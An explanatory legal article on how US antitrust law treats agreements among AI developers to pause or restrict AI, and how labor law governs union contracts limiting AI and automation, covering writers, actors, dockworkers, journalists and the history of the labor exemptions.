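# Antitrust and labor law on private agreements to restrict AI

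## How antitrust law and labor law treat an agreement to limit a technology

In the United States, a private agreement to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) can fall under both antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses, and labor law, which governs how workers organize and bargain with their employers. The same promise not to deploy an AI system can be treated in opposite ways under these laws, depending on who makes it and to whom. Film studios might make that promise to a writers' union in contract talks, a process that federal labor law encourages. Courts are suspicious when competing AI companies make it to one another, because the companies are agreeing to withhold a product.

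Antitrust law and labor law start from different assumptions about competition, as Justice John Paul Stevens explained in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Pro Football, Inc.* (1996). The Sherman Act, the oldest federal antitrust statute, rests on the assumption that free competition among businesses produces the best prices, and national labor policy on the assumption that unregulated competition among workers pushes wages lower than they should be. Either assumption can fail in a particular case. Stevens did not vouch for the second, but he thought Congress had plainly legislated on that basis. The majority disagreed with him about who should win, but it also recognized the conflict between the two fields, observing that antitrust law often forbids the joint discussions that collective bargaining requires.

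### Why developers might want a joint limit

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete for customers, staff and investment. This puts any developer that adopts a capability limit on its own at a disadvantage. A capability limit is a promise not to develop, release or use an AI system with a specified ability, either at all or until some condition is met. Suppose two developers both believe that a new kind of system is too risky to release this year. If both wait, neither loses ground to the other. If only one waits, it loses customers and the risky system reaches the public anyway. Each therefore has a commercial reason to release its system regardless of what the other does, and both may release even though both would have preferred that neither did. Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes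 Amanda Askell and colleagues, who call this a collective action problem.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which cites "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, and did not propose a private pact. According to Lawfare, one leading developer has gone further and said that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a conditional forecast by an interested company, and it requires nothing of the company until rivals act. But it shows why a coordinated pause, an agreement among developers to stop or delay AI development under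 shared conditions, could appeal to firms that would never stop alone.

A mutual promise to restrict AI works by removing each developer's fear that a rival will take its customers, but antitrust law exists to preserve that competitive pressure. Paying subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, as Fortune reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

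### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Such a suit relies on section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890. The section outlaws "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that is "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States" or with foreign nations. A plaintiff has to prove both an agreement and a restraint of trade. A developer that decides on its own to shelve a model has made no agreement, so section 1 does not apply. Other antitrust provisions cover monopolies and mergers.

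The Supreme Court has long read section 1 to forbid only unreasonable restraints. It restated that reading, and the tests that go with it, in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). Read literally, the second element would outlaw most business dealings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, gives the example of two people who form a partnership. They restrain trade in some sense, since they stop competing with each other, but they may do so reasonably.

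Antitrust law's treatment of an agreement depends largely on how the parties are related. A horizontal agreement is one between competitors, such as two developers who promise each other not to release a model that can write malicious software. A vertical agreement is one between firms at different levels of supply, such as a developer and a corporate customer who agree that the customer will not use the model for that purpose. Even if the restriction is identical, customers lose competition they would otherwise have had when competitors agree to it, whereas a vertical restriction often poses no danger to competition unless the firm that imposes it has market power, the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output.

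### How courts decide what is unreasonable

Courts apply the per se rule to a small group of agreements, which are illegal regardless of their effects or the reasons for them. The Supreme Court reserves this treatment for restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output," and typically only horizontal agreements qualify. The standard examples are price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets. Felstead adds agreements to restrict output, the category most obviously relevant to a promise to withhold an AI system. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the defendants cannot justify it, so developers who faced the per se rule could not defend their promise by showing that the withheld system was dangerous.

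The rule saves courts a long factual inquiry and lets businesses know in advance what to avoid, but it can also condemn a particular agreement that did no harm. In an opinion Felstead quotes, a federal appeals court called this the rule's "virtue/vice," since judges presume that a whole class of conduct is harmful without examining the case in front of them.

Courts judge nearly everything else, including almost all vertical agreements, under the rule of reason. This test weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. *American Express* divides the work into three steps, with the burden of proof passing between the sides:

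1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale, a way in which the restraint helps competition.
3. If the defendant succeeds in turn, the plaintiff must show that the defendant could reasonably have obtained the same benefits by means less harmful to competition.

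Plaintiffs can meet the first burden directly or indirectly. Direct proof is evidence of actual harm, such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality. In a case against AI developers, plaintiffs might show that subscribers paid the same fee for weaker models than competition would have given them. Indirect proof is evidence that the defendants have market power, plus some evidence that the restraint harms competition. Either way, the court usually has to define the relevant market first, by working out which products buyers or producers would treat as substitutes. The parties in an AI case could dispute this at length, because the court would have to decide whether a freely downloadable model competes with a paid subscription, or a coding assistant with a general chatbot.

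A horizontal agreement is also easier to challenge because the plaintiff may not have to define the market precisely. The plaintiffs in *American Express* argued that they did not need to define the market because they had shown that fees went up. The Court rejected this argument because the restraint was vertical. It distinguished earlier decisions on horizontal restraints, in which it had found harm without needing to define the market precisely.

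At the second step, the defendant must show a benefit to competition, and a benefit to public safety does not automatically count as one.

The "quick look" is an abbreviated form of the rule of reason that falls between the two tests. A court may use it when, in the words of a Supreme Court decision that Felstead quotes, "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that the arrangement would harm customers and markets. The plaintiff then does not have to provide a full market analysis, but the defendants can still try to justify the arrangement, which the per se rule does not allow. A quick look can also favor defendants. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about college athletes' compensation, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) noted that a quick look sometimes lets a court determine a restraint's anticompetitive effects "or lack thereof." The Court found a quick look unsuitable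 in that case and applied the ordinary rule of reason.

A court's choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason can decide a lawsuit before anyone hears evidence about AI. The parties dispute whether there was an agreement and what kind it was if the per se rule applies, while under the rule of reason they dispute markets, effects and alternatives, and the plaintiff can lose at the first step.

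### Who can sue, and what they can win

Four kinds of plaintiff can act against an unlawful agreement, and none needs the consent of the others. The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act directly. It can ask a court to stop a violation, and only it can bring criminal charges. A violation of Section 1 is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, and by up to ten years in prison. A court can raise the maximum fine to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss if either amount exceeds $100 million. According to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Statutes*, an archived chapter of its manual for prosecutors, the department in practice reserves prosecution for "naked" restraints among competitors, which fall under the per se rule.

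The FTC sues under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition." It does not technically enforce the Sherman Act, but the Supreme Court has held that every violation of that act also violates the FTC statute's ban. The FTC has no criminal powers. State attorneys general can bring federal antitrust suits on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust laws.

Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. A business or consumer injured by a violation can ask for a court order against the practice and for treble damages, which are three times the loss. If a court found that an agreement among developers had cost subscribers $200 million, the damages would be $600 million. A successful plaintiff also recovers reasonable attorneys' fees. FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* calls treble damages and legal costs a far greater deterrent than criminal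 sanctions. So even if the current administration tolerated a safety agreement, customers could still sue the developers who joined it.

With stakes like these, doubt about the law can itself discourage cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that developers may avoid joint safety work even where it would probably survive a legal challenge. The argument is plausible, but his evidence is mostly that developers, including Anthropic, have asked for clearer rules. He also suggests that fear of scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models only in a joint exercise in 2025, but he cites no document or witness to confirm this.

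### Collective bargaining and competing employers

Labor law addresses a different problem. In the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the Wagner Act), Congress found that employees without full freedom of association bargain on unequal terms with employers organized as corporations, and that this inequality depresses wages and purchasing power. Congress responded by protecting workers who combine. Employees may choose a union to represent them as a group, called the bargaining unit, and the union negotiates one contract for everyone in it. By contrast, independent businesses that agreed on a common price for what they sell would be committing a textbook antitrust violation.

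Once employees have chosen a union, the employer and the union must meet at reasonable times and, if either asks, bargain in good faith over wages, hours, safety practices and other mandatory subjects. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), in *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, notes that some managerial decisions, including certain operational changes, may fall outside the mandatory subjects. Even then, the employer must bargain over the decision's effects on employees in the unit. A studio might argue that its choice of software is one of these managerial decisions, but it would still have to negotiate over how the software affects writers' jobs.

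Under labor law, the duty to bargain requires an employer and a union to negotiate in good faith, but it does not require either to make a concession. If good-faith talks reach a true impasse, the employer may put its last offer into effect. A union that wants a ban on an AI system therefore has to win it by persuasion, by giving up something else, or by threatening to strike.

By default that negotiation involves a single employer, and often a single worksite, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Collective bargaining beyond the worksite*. But competing employers can choose to negotiate one contract with a union together, which is called multi-employer bargaining. A union may propose this but cannot insist on it, the Economic Policy Institute adds. The practice "long antedated the Wagner Act," as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Bonanno Linen Service v. NLRB* (1982), and it became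 more common as employers sought to match the growing strength of unions. An employer that joins may not withdraw after negotiations have begun unless the circumstances are unusual, under a rule that the NLRB adopted in 1958 and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described in 2004.

Multi-employer bargaining was common when the Supreme Court decided *Brown*. According to Labor Department figures attached to the decision, 522 of the 1,186 major bargaining units in private industry, or 44 percent, were multi-employer. They covered about 2.3 million workers, and 337 of the units were in construction. The figures are three decades old and exclude units of fewer than 1,000 workers, so they do not show how common the practice is today.

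When this form of bargaining is used to restrict AI, it raises questions under both antitrust and labor law. If several studios sign one contract that forbids a certain AI system, each makes a promise to the union, but the studios also agree among themselves that none will gain an advantage by using it. In that respect, the contract is a horizontal agreement much like the one the developers would make. Because a union is involved, the labor exemptions may apply, which take some union activity and some bargained agreements outside antitrust liability.

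## Union contracts that restrict AI and automation, and the labor law behind them

Few union contracts in the United States ban AI outright. Most clauses that unions have won let an employer use the technology if the employer warns the union in advance, gets the worker's consent, or pays as if a person had done the work. The main exceptions are on the docks of the East and Gulf Coasts, where employers have promised not to use certain machines at all. Labor law determines whether a union may strike to get such a clause, and whether the clause is lawful when it keeps another company's product out of the workplace.

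### What writers and actors have won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers. It bargains with an alliance that negotiates jointly for the major studios and streaming services, so its contracts bind companies that compete with one another. The agreement that ended the writers' 2023 strike added an article on generative AI (WGA, 2023). The studios agreed that AI is not a person and therefore not a "writer," and that AI-generated text is not "literary material," the contract's term for the work that earns a writer pay and credit.

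These definitions matter because a studio normally pays less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so it could otherwise save money by generating a first draft with a chatbot and hiring a writer to fix it. Under the 2023 terms, the studio must tell the writer that the draft came from AI. It must also pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for writers who start with no assigned material. The AI draft does not count as source material when the union determines screen credit. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the usual rewrite minimum applies because there is now a human-written screenplay to revise.

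A studio may not require a writer to use a program that generates script text, but it may require the use of software that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use ChatGPT needs the studio's consent. The article does not stop a studio from generating scripts itself. The two sides also left open whether writers can object when a studio uses their scripts to train AI models, and each reserved its legal rights on that question.

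The successor contract runs until May 2030 and keeps all of these protections, according to a summary for members by the WGA (2026). It also requires studios to notify the union about some training licenses. Under the full text, also from the WGA (2026), this duty applies only when a studio is paid to let an unaffiliated company train a commercial, public-facing AI system on covered scripts, so a studio that trains its own model on the same scripts does not have to give notice. The union can ask for a meeting about a license, including about payment to writers, but the studio does not have to agree to pay anything.

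Members of SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and other performers, face a more direct form of replacement. The union's contracts distinguish a digital replica, which is a computer-generated likeness of a real performer, from a synthetic performer, which is generated by AI and does not depict a particular person. Under the 2023 film and television contract, a producer needed a performer's consent to use a replica, and the request had to include a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Because a synthetic performer depicts no one who could consent, the producer instead had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

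SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for video games, which followed a strike of almost eleven months, also requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. During a strike, performers can suspend their consent to the creation of new material. Without that right, a game company could keep producing a striking actor's lines with a replica, which would make the strike much less effective.

The union's 2025 commercials contract lets producers use digital replicas and synthetic performers but requires them to pay for it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A producer who uses a digital replica pays the performer as if the performer had appeared in person. If a commercial combines a synthetic performer with at least one human in a principal on-camera role, the producer must pay one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions, within 30 days of the first broadcast. This payment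 removes much of the saving from using a synthetic performer.

The 2026 film and television contract comes closer to a prohibition. Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026) reports that, under the contract, producers "do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role" unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Union members ratified the contract with 91.4 percent in favor, according to Screen Daily (2026). A statement of intention is weaker than a promise, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports, citing insiders, that the two sides did not define "significant additional value." But the producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with both a union actor and a digital replica of one.

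The clause's strength probably lies in its remedy. If the producer and the union cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have been paid, TheWrap reports. If damages were capped at that amount, a producer could use a synthetic performer first and, at worst, pay afterward what an actor would have cost.

### The dockworkers' bans

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. It bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. Their current agreement, USMX's *Master Contract*, followed a three-day strike in 2024 and runs until September 30, 2030. It contains some of the strictest technology terms in any American contract:

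- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers.
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that lift containers on and off vessels.
- They may not use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to perform clerical functions.

The ban on full automation is narrow because the contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction." It arguably does not cover a crane that mostly runs itself under a worker's supervision. The previous contract, from 2018, had a similar ban, and FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?* describes a dispute over what it covered. The union objected to a gate system at the Port of Mobile that processed trucks without its members. Sources told reporters that the system had operated since 2008, and it was not clear that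 the gate counted as fully automated.

The clerical ban has no such definition. It covers the work of clerks and checkers, who record cargo, plan how to load ships and keep time sheets. The next sentence of the contract requires employers to bring any technology that affects this work to a joint committee, and mentions systems that read text from images. The two sentences are hard to reconcile because a committee has little to consider if the technology is already forbidden. An arbitrator might have to decide whether software that reads container numbers is AI performing a clerical function or a tool that a clerk uses.

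For other new technology, the contract requires an employer to write to the union and the alliance before buying the equipment and describe its effects on safety, productivity and staffing. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on terms. If they fail, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the remaining issues. Any that are still unresolved go to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can therefore delay a machine for months but can't veto it. An operator that violates these rules owes $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor.

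Fortune (2025) described the result as a compromise that gives ports more leeway to modernize. For example, a terminal can install new remotely operated cranes to stack containers in the yard, but it needs at least one operator per crane when it is serving trucks and ships at the same time.

The docks also have a much older rule that charges employers for using technology. In 1960 an arbitration board chaired by Emanuel Stein ordered shipping lines to pay into a fund for each ton of containerized cargo that workers outside the ILA had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The charge rose with the ship's automation, from 35 cents a ton on a conventional ship to one dollar on a ship fitted mainly for containers. Employers still pay such royalties, which now fund extra wages and health care. Like the fee for synthetic performers in commercials, the charge lets employers adopt the technology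 and gives workers part of the savings.

The West Coast dockworkers' union has bargained for nearly the opposite. Its contract allows "no interference by the Union with the Employers' right to operate efficiently," according to a passage published by the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for the employers. In the same contract, the union and employers also recognize that robotic terminals will displace workers. Both coasts are subject to the same federal labor law, so the difference comes from what each union sought and what it accepted in return.

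### How an arbitrator enforced an AI clause

After Politico introduced two AI tools in 2024, journalists there and at its sister publication E&E News tested whether they could enforce the AI terms of their union contract. The contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI that would materially change their duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

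One tool, Live Summaries, posted automated coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's home page. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, let paying subscribers generate reports of about 500 words that cited the journalists' articles. In August 2024, the union filed grievances, the formal complaints that start a contract dispute. The case went to a hearing on July 11, 2025, as Chris Roush reported in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (2025).

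The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. He found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain, and that no editor had reviewed the output of either tool, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The summaries contained uncorrected factual errors, and the reports contained "glaring errors." He wrote that AI, "as used in these instances," could not yet match human work for accuracy and reliability, a finding limited to two products judged against one newsroom's standards.

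The company and the union then spent months negotiating a remedy. Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). Both accounts come from the winning side, but they show that a clause can lead to a product's withdrawal without banning anything. The process can also be slow, as the award came more than a year after the convention ended. The dockworkers' daily penalty is better suited to such delays, because the cost of a violation grows while the dispute continues.

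The union called the ruling a precedent for the news industry. The ruling may persuade other arbitrators, but it binds only the parties to the contract. Arbitration awards are hard to overturn because, since *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car Corp.* (1960), federal courts have enforced them as long as the arbitrator was interpreting the contract, even if the judges would have read it differently.

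### Whether employers must bargain over technology

An employer may agree to a technology clause and is then generally bound by it. If the employer refuses, the union's options depend on whether technology is a mandatory subject of bargaining. Under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), neither side may insist on a non-mandatory subject to the point of deadlock, so a union can propose a clause on such a subject but cannot lawfully strike to get it. Whether the subject is mandatory also affects whether the clause is exempt from antitrust law.

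The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964). A manufacturer had dismissed the maintenance workers at its California plant and replaced them with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same place. The Court held that the company should have bargained over the decision. It noted that the company had not changed its basic operation or invested capital, and had wanted to cut labor costs, a problem that unions and employers can address in negotiation.

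Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to limit its reach. He wrote that a company had no duty to bargain over a decision to invest in "labor-saving machinery," because such decisions lie "at the core of entrepreneurial control." Two other justices joined his opinion. It did not bind later courts, but it has shaped much of the argument since, and an employer that wanted to adopt AI without bargaining would probably cite it first.

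In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Court adopted part of Stewart's approach. A cleaning contractor had ended its work at a nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Court held that the contractor did not have to bargain over the decision to leave, but did have to bargain over its effects, such as severance pay. When a decision changes the scope of a business and also costs jobs, the employer must bargain over it only if the benefit to labor relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide how this test applies to automation, leaving such cases to "their particular facts."

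The NLRB's rulings do not settle whether employers must bargain over automation. In *Renton News Record* (1962), the Board ruled against newspaper publishers that had changed their printing process without bargaining with the printers' union. But in *Otis Elevator* (1984), a plurality of the Board treated investment in labor-saving machinery as a decision about the direction of a business, which is generally outside the duty to bargain unless the decision depended on labor costs. The Board has been readier to require bargaining over technology that monitors workers. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), it held that an employer had to bargain before installing hidden cameras.

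Many uses of AI resemble the contracting-out in *Fibreboard* more than the labor-saving machinery Stewart described. A studio that replaced its script readers with a chatbot subscription would get the same reports on the same scripts. It would commit little capital, and its main reason would probably be the cost of labor, so the case for mandatory bargaining is strong. The case is weaker if the studio stops making scripted television and opens a service where customers generate their own videos, because the studio has then changed its line of business, even though script readers might lose their jobs either way.

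Even when the subject is mandatory, a union may have given up its right to bargain. Many contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lets the employer make listed decisions alone, and an employer might argue that a general power to "change methods" includes AI. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), a dispute over cameras in truck cabs, the Board held that such an argument requires a clear and unmistakable waiver. It had used a standard more favorable to employers since 2019. The Board's position tends to change with its membership. A specific AI clause such as Politico's protects the union against these shifts, because the duty to give notice comes from the contract.

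### The ban on hot cargo agreements

Some technology clauses restrict what an employer may buy as well as how it runs its own workplace. These clauses may violate section 8(e) of the National Labor Relations Act, which Congress added in 1959 to outlaw "hot cargo" agreements. In a typical hot cargo agreement, a trucking company promised a union not to carry goods from a manufacturer with which the union had a dispute. Congress wanted to keep businesses from being drawn into other companies' labor disputes. Section 8(e) prohibits a union and an employer from agreeing that the employer will stop using or dealing in another employer's products, or stop doing business with any other person. Such a clause is void, though Congress made exceptions for construction sites and the garment industry.

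Read literally, the section would void almost any contract that keeps a labor-saving product out of a workplace. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967). The contractor on a Philadelphia housing project had ordered about 3,600 doors cut and fitted at the factory. Carpenters had traditionally done that work on site, and their union's contract provided that members would not handle prefitted doors. The carpenters refused to hang the doors, and the contractor replaced them with blank ones. An association of door manufacturers complained to the NLRB.

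The Court upheld the clause 5–4, distinguishing primary pressure, which concerns a union's own employer, from secondary pressure, which uses that employer to influence someone else. The test was whether the agreement concerned "the labor relations of the contracting employer vis-à-vis his own employees." The carpenters wanted to keep work they had always done and did not care whether the door factory paid well or had a union. The manufacturers' lost sales were a side effect of a dispute between the contractor and its own workers.

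In his dissent, Stewart argued that the carpenters were boycotting a product, that the statute's words covered product boycotts, and that Congress had made no exception for a union trying to protect its jobs. The majority relied instead on the law's history and purpose. The carpenters had used their boycott to defend existing work, and the Court did not decide whether workers could lawfully use one to acquire new tasks when the product did not threaten their jobs.

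A further limit came from *NLRB v. Enterprise Association of Pipefitters* (1977). A general contractor had specified heating and cooling units whose internal pipes the factory had already cut and installed. The pipefitters' contract with their employer, a subcontractor, reserved that work for them. They refused to install the units, but the subcontractor had no power to change the specification. The Court treated the refusal as secondary pressure because only the general contractor could give the pipefitters what they wanted. Courts call this the right-of-control test.

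### The container cases

The carpenters' case was simple in one respect, because a prefitted door replaces a recognizable task. Shipping containers changed cargo handling so much that it was no longer obvious which work belonged to the longshoremen. They had loaded and unloaded cargo piece by piece at the pier. With containers, other workers could pack the goods inland, and a crane could move a whole container at once.

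The ILA responded with the Rules on Containers, which generally required longshoremen to pack or unpack a container at the pier if anyone other than the cargo owner's employees would otherwise do it within 50 miles of the port. A shipping line that broke the rules owed $1,000 per container. Trucking and freight companies objected that the union was taking work from their employees. The NLRB agreed because those employees were already packing containers away from the pier.

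In *NLRB v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board should have looked first at the work longshoremen did before containers arrived, and then at how the agreement tried to preserve that work under the new conditions. The Court also stated two requirements that still govern work-preservation clauses. The union must aim to preserve work that its members have traditionally done, and the employer that signs the contract must have the power to assign that work to them.

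The Board then upheld most of the rules but rejected parts of them, reasoning that containers had eliminated some of the old pier work and that the union could not claim other work to replace it. In its second decision, in 1985, the Court upheld the rules in full. It reasoned that workers should not lose the protection of the work-preservation doctrine just because an innovation had made their old tasks unnecessary. Harm to truckers and warehouse workers did not make the agreement unlawful either, unless there was evidence that the union had meant to pressure their employers. The ruling on eliminated tasks is probably the most useful part of the container cases for unions that face AI, because an employer can nearly always argue that a new system has abolished a task rather than transferred it to someone else.

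Courts have continued to read the tests generously. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an NLRB decision about a new terminal in Charleston where state employees operated the cranes. The ILA had sued USMX and shipping lines that used the terminal, claiming that the Master Contract reserved the crane work for its members. The shipping lines could not tell South Carolina whom to employ, but the Board and the court accepted their ability to send ships to other terminals as enough control.

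These cases influenced the drafting of the current USMX contract. Shipping lines may sell chassis, the wheeled frames that carry containers by road, only to buyers who agree to keep using the same ILA-represented mechanics until the contract expires. The section is labeled a work-preservation measure and disclaims any expansion of the union's jurisdiction. That wording helps but does not settle whether the clause is lawful, because the clause still restricts whom an outside company can use for its repairs. This puts it closer to the limits of section 8(e) than a rule about a terminal's own cranes.

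### Why the container rules fell under shipping law

The ILA won both container cases in the Supreme Court but lost its container rules under federal shipping law. Shipping lines are common carriers, meaning they offer transport to the public and owe legal duties to every customer. Federal shipping statutes prohibit them from discriminating unreasonably among those customers. The lines had put the container rules into their tariffs, the published terms on which they carry cargo. Under those rules, a line could treat the same container differently depending on whether its packer was inside the 50-mile limit, or whether the cargo's owner had hired an outside firm to pack it.

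The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), which enforces these statutes, ruled in 1987 that the practice was unlawful, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision the following year. Congress had exempted maritime labor agreements from much of shipping law, but not the rates and practices that a carrier must publish in its tariff, even when they came from a labor agreement. The shipping lines therefore could not impose the rules on their customers, even though labor law allowed a union to ask for them.

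Dock employers still file their labor contract with the Federal Maritime Commission, most recently in March 2025, according to the agency's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*. An appendix to the contract reprints what remains of the Rules on Containers. The 50-mile requirement is gone, and so are rules 1 and 2, although a penalty clause still refers to them. A union that negotiates AI terms in another regulated industry could have the same problem if the employer carries out those terms by treating some customers differently from others.

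### A ban on AI-generated scripts from outside

No current WGA contract forbids studios from buying scripts that an outside company has generated with AI. If the union won such a clause in 2030, the clause would on its face violate section 8(e), because the studios would be agreeing with a union not to buy another company's product. It would be lawful only if it qualified as a work-preservation agreement.

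The union would start from a strong position on that question. Writers have written scripts for these studios for generations, and an AI-generated script replaces that work much as a prefitted door replaced the carpenters' cutting and fitting. Under the 1980 container decision, the analysis begins with the writers' traditional work, so the supplier would not answer the claim by arguing that it employs engineers and takes no work from any writer. The clause also would not fail merely because AI suppliers lost customers.

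The clause would be more vulnerable if it covered work that the union's members had never done. Studios also buy finished films, sometimes from foreign producers whose writers have no connection with the WGA. If the clause barred a studio from distributing a foreign film because its script came from AI, the studio could argue that the union was trying to gain new work for its members. The union would do better to limit the clause to scripts that a studio would otherwise have commissioned or bought from writers under the contract.

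The right-of-control test would be harder to satisfy where the studio does not choose the script. A studio that commissions a series can decide who writes it, but a production company may have no say if a streaming service hires it to film a script the service already owns. If the writers refused to work with that script, they would resemble the pipefitters in the 1977 case, because their employer could not give them what they wanted. The Charleston decision might help them, since a production company can turn down a job, just as a shipping line can avoid a port. But a court might not treat the power to refuse a contract as the power to assign the writing. The problem would mostly disappear if the streaming service had signed the clause itself.

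The union's purpose matters as much as the clause's scope. Studios could probably agree not to use AI-generated scripts in place of their own writers' work. But a promise to buy nothing from an AI developer until it stopped training on copyrighted scripts, or withdrew a model the union considered dangerous, would target the developer's conduct, which is the kind of secondary pressure section 8(e) forbids. This is true even if the union's concern is sincere and many members of the public share it. A union can use its contract to limit its own employer's use of AI, but the work-preservation doctrine gives it little room to control what AI developers build.

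## Why union agreements are exempt from antitrust law, and when they lose the exemption

A clause that satisfies labor law can still face a challenge under the Sherman Act. If the major studios promised the WGA not to use AI-generated scripts, a company that sells such scripts could sue the studios and the union for restraining trade. The defendants would rely on one of two labor exemptions. The statutory exemption comes from acts of Congress and protects a union that acts alone in its own interest. The nonstatutory exemption, which courts have inferred from federal labor policy, protects agreements that unions and employers reach through collective bargaining. Both exemptions developed over decades of disputes, several of which involved machines.

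### The boycott of machine-hooped barrels

In the 1890s the Oxley Stave Company made barrels and casks in Kansas City, Kansas, and sold many of them to meatpackers. It had installed machines that hooped the barrels more cheaply than coopers, who made barrels by hand. In November 1895 a committee from the coopers' union told the company to stop using the machines. The union and a federation of other local unions then threatened a boycott. They planned to ask union members across the United States, Canada and Europe not to buy goods packed in machine-hooped barrels, so that packers would stop ordering the barrels.

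The company obtained an injunction, and a divided federal appeals court upheld it in *Hopkins v. Oxley Stave Co.* (8th Cir. 1897). The court applied the common law of conspiracy rather than the Sherman Act. It reasoned that workers could quit together over pay but could not frighten away a manufacturer's customers to control "what kind of implements he shall use." The court also considered the public's loss, reasoning that if this boycott was lawful, workers could organize other boycotts against harvesters, steam looms, printing presses and sewing machines.

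Judge Henry Caldwell dissented, arguing that the "conspiracy" was an agreement not to buy certain goods and the "threats" were notices of that agreement. He quoted a sworn statement from the union's president that customers had once returned 47 of the 50 machine-made barrels in a shipment, and that competition from the cheap barrels had already led one employer to cut coopers' pay. The majority gave the wage argument little weight because Oxley itself had not threatened a pay cut and only one of the defendants worked there. Over the next four decades, Congress moved the law toward Caldwell's position.

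### How Congress protected unions that act alone

The Sherman Act of 1890 did not mention unions, but federal courts soon applied it to them. In *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908), the Supreme Court used it against a union's boycott of a hat manufacturer. Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 6 declares that human labor is "not a commodity or article of commerce" and that the antitrust laws do not forbid unions to exist or to pursue their legitimate aims. Section 20 limits injunctions in disputes over terms of employment. It also provides that certain peaceful acts, such as quitting work, urging others to quit and refusing to buy from a party to the dispute, do not violate any federal law.

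The Supreme Court read both sections narrowly. In *Duplex v. Deering* (1921), it held that section 20 covered only disputes between an employer and its own employees. Under that reading, the Kansas City coopers would probably have lost again, since almost none of them worked for Oxley. Congress rejected the reading in the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which defined labor disputes more broadly and took away most of the federal courts' power to issue injunctions in such disputes.

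Because that act dealt with injunctions, the government argued that it could still prosecute unions for the same conduct. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941). Two unions, the carpenters and the machinists, both claimed the work of erecting and dismantling machinery at the Anheuser-Busch brewery in St. Louis. When the company gave the work to the machinists, the carpenters went on strike, picketed the brewery and asked union members and their friends not to buy its beer. The government brought criminal charges against four of the carpenters' officials.

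The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the officials. It read the Sherman, Clayton and Norris-LaGuardia Acts together and concluded that conduct listed in section 20 is not a crime under the Sherman Act. The decision set two conditions for what lawyers now call the statutory labor exemption:

- The union acts in its own interest.
- The union does not combine with non-labor groups.

If a union meets both conditions, a court may not ask whether its goal is wise or selfish. The union's campaign against an AI system therefore stays protected even if a judge thinks the system would benefit the public. Benefit to the public was one of the grounds for the *Hopkins* injunction.

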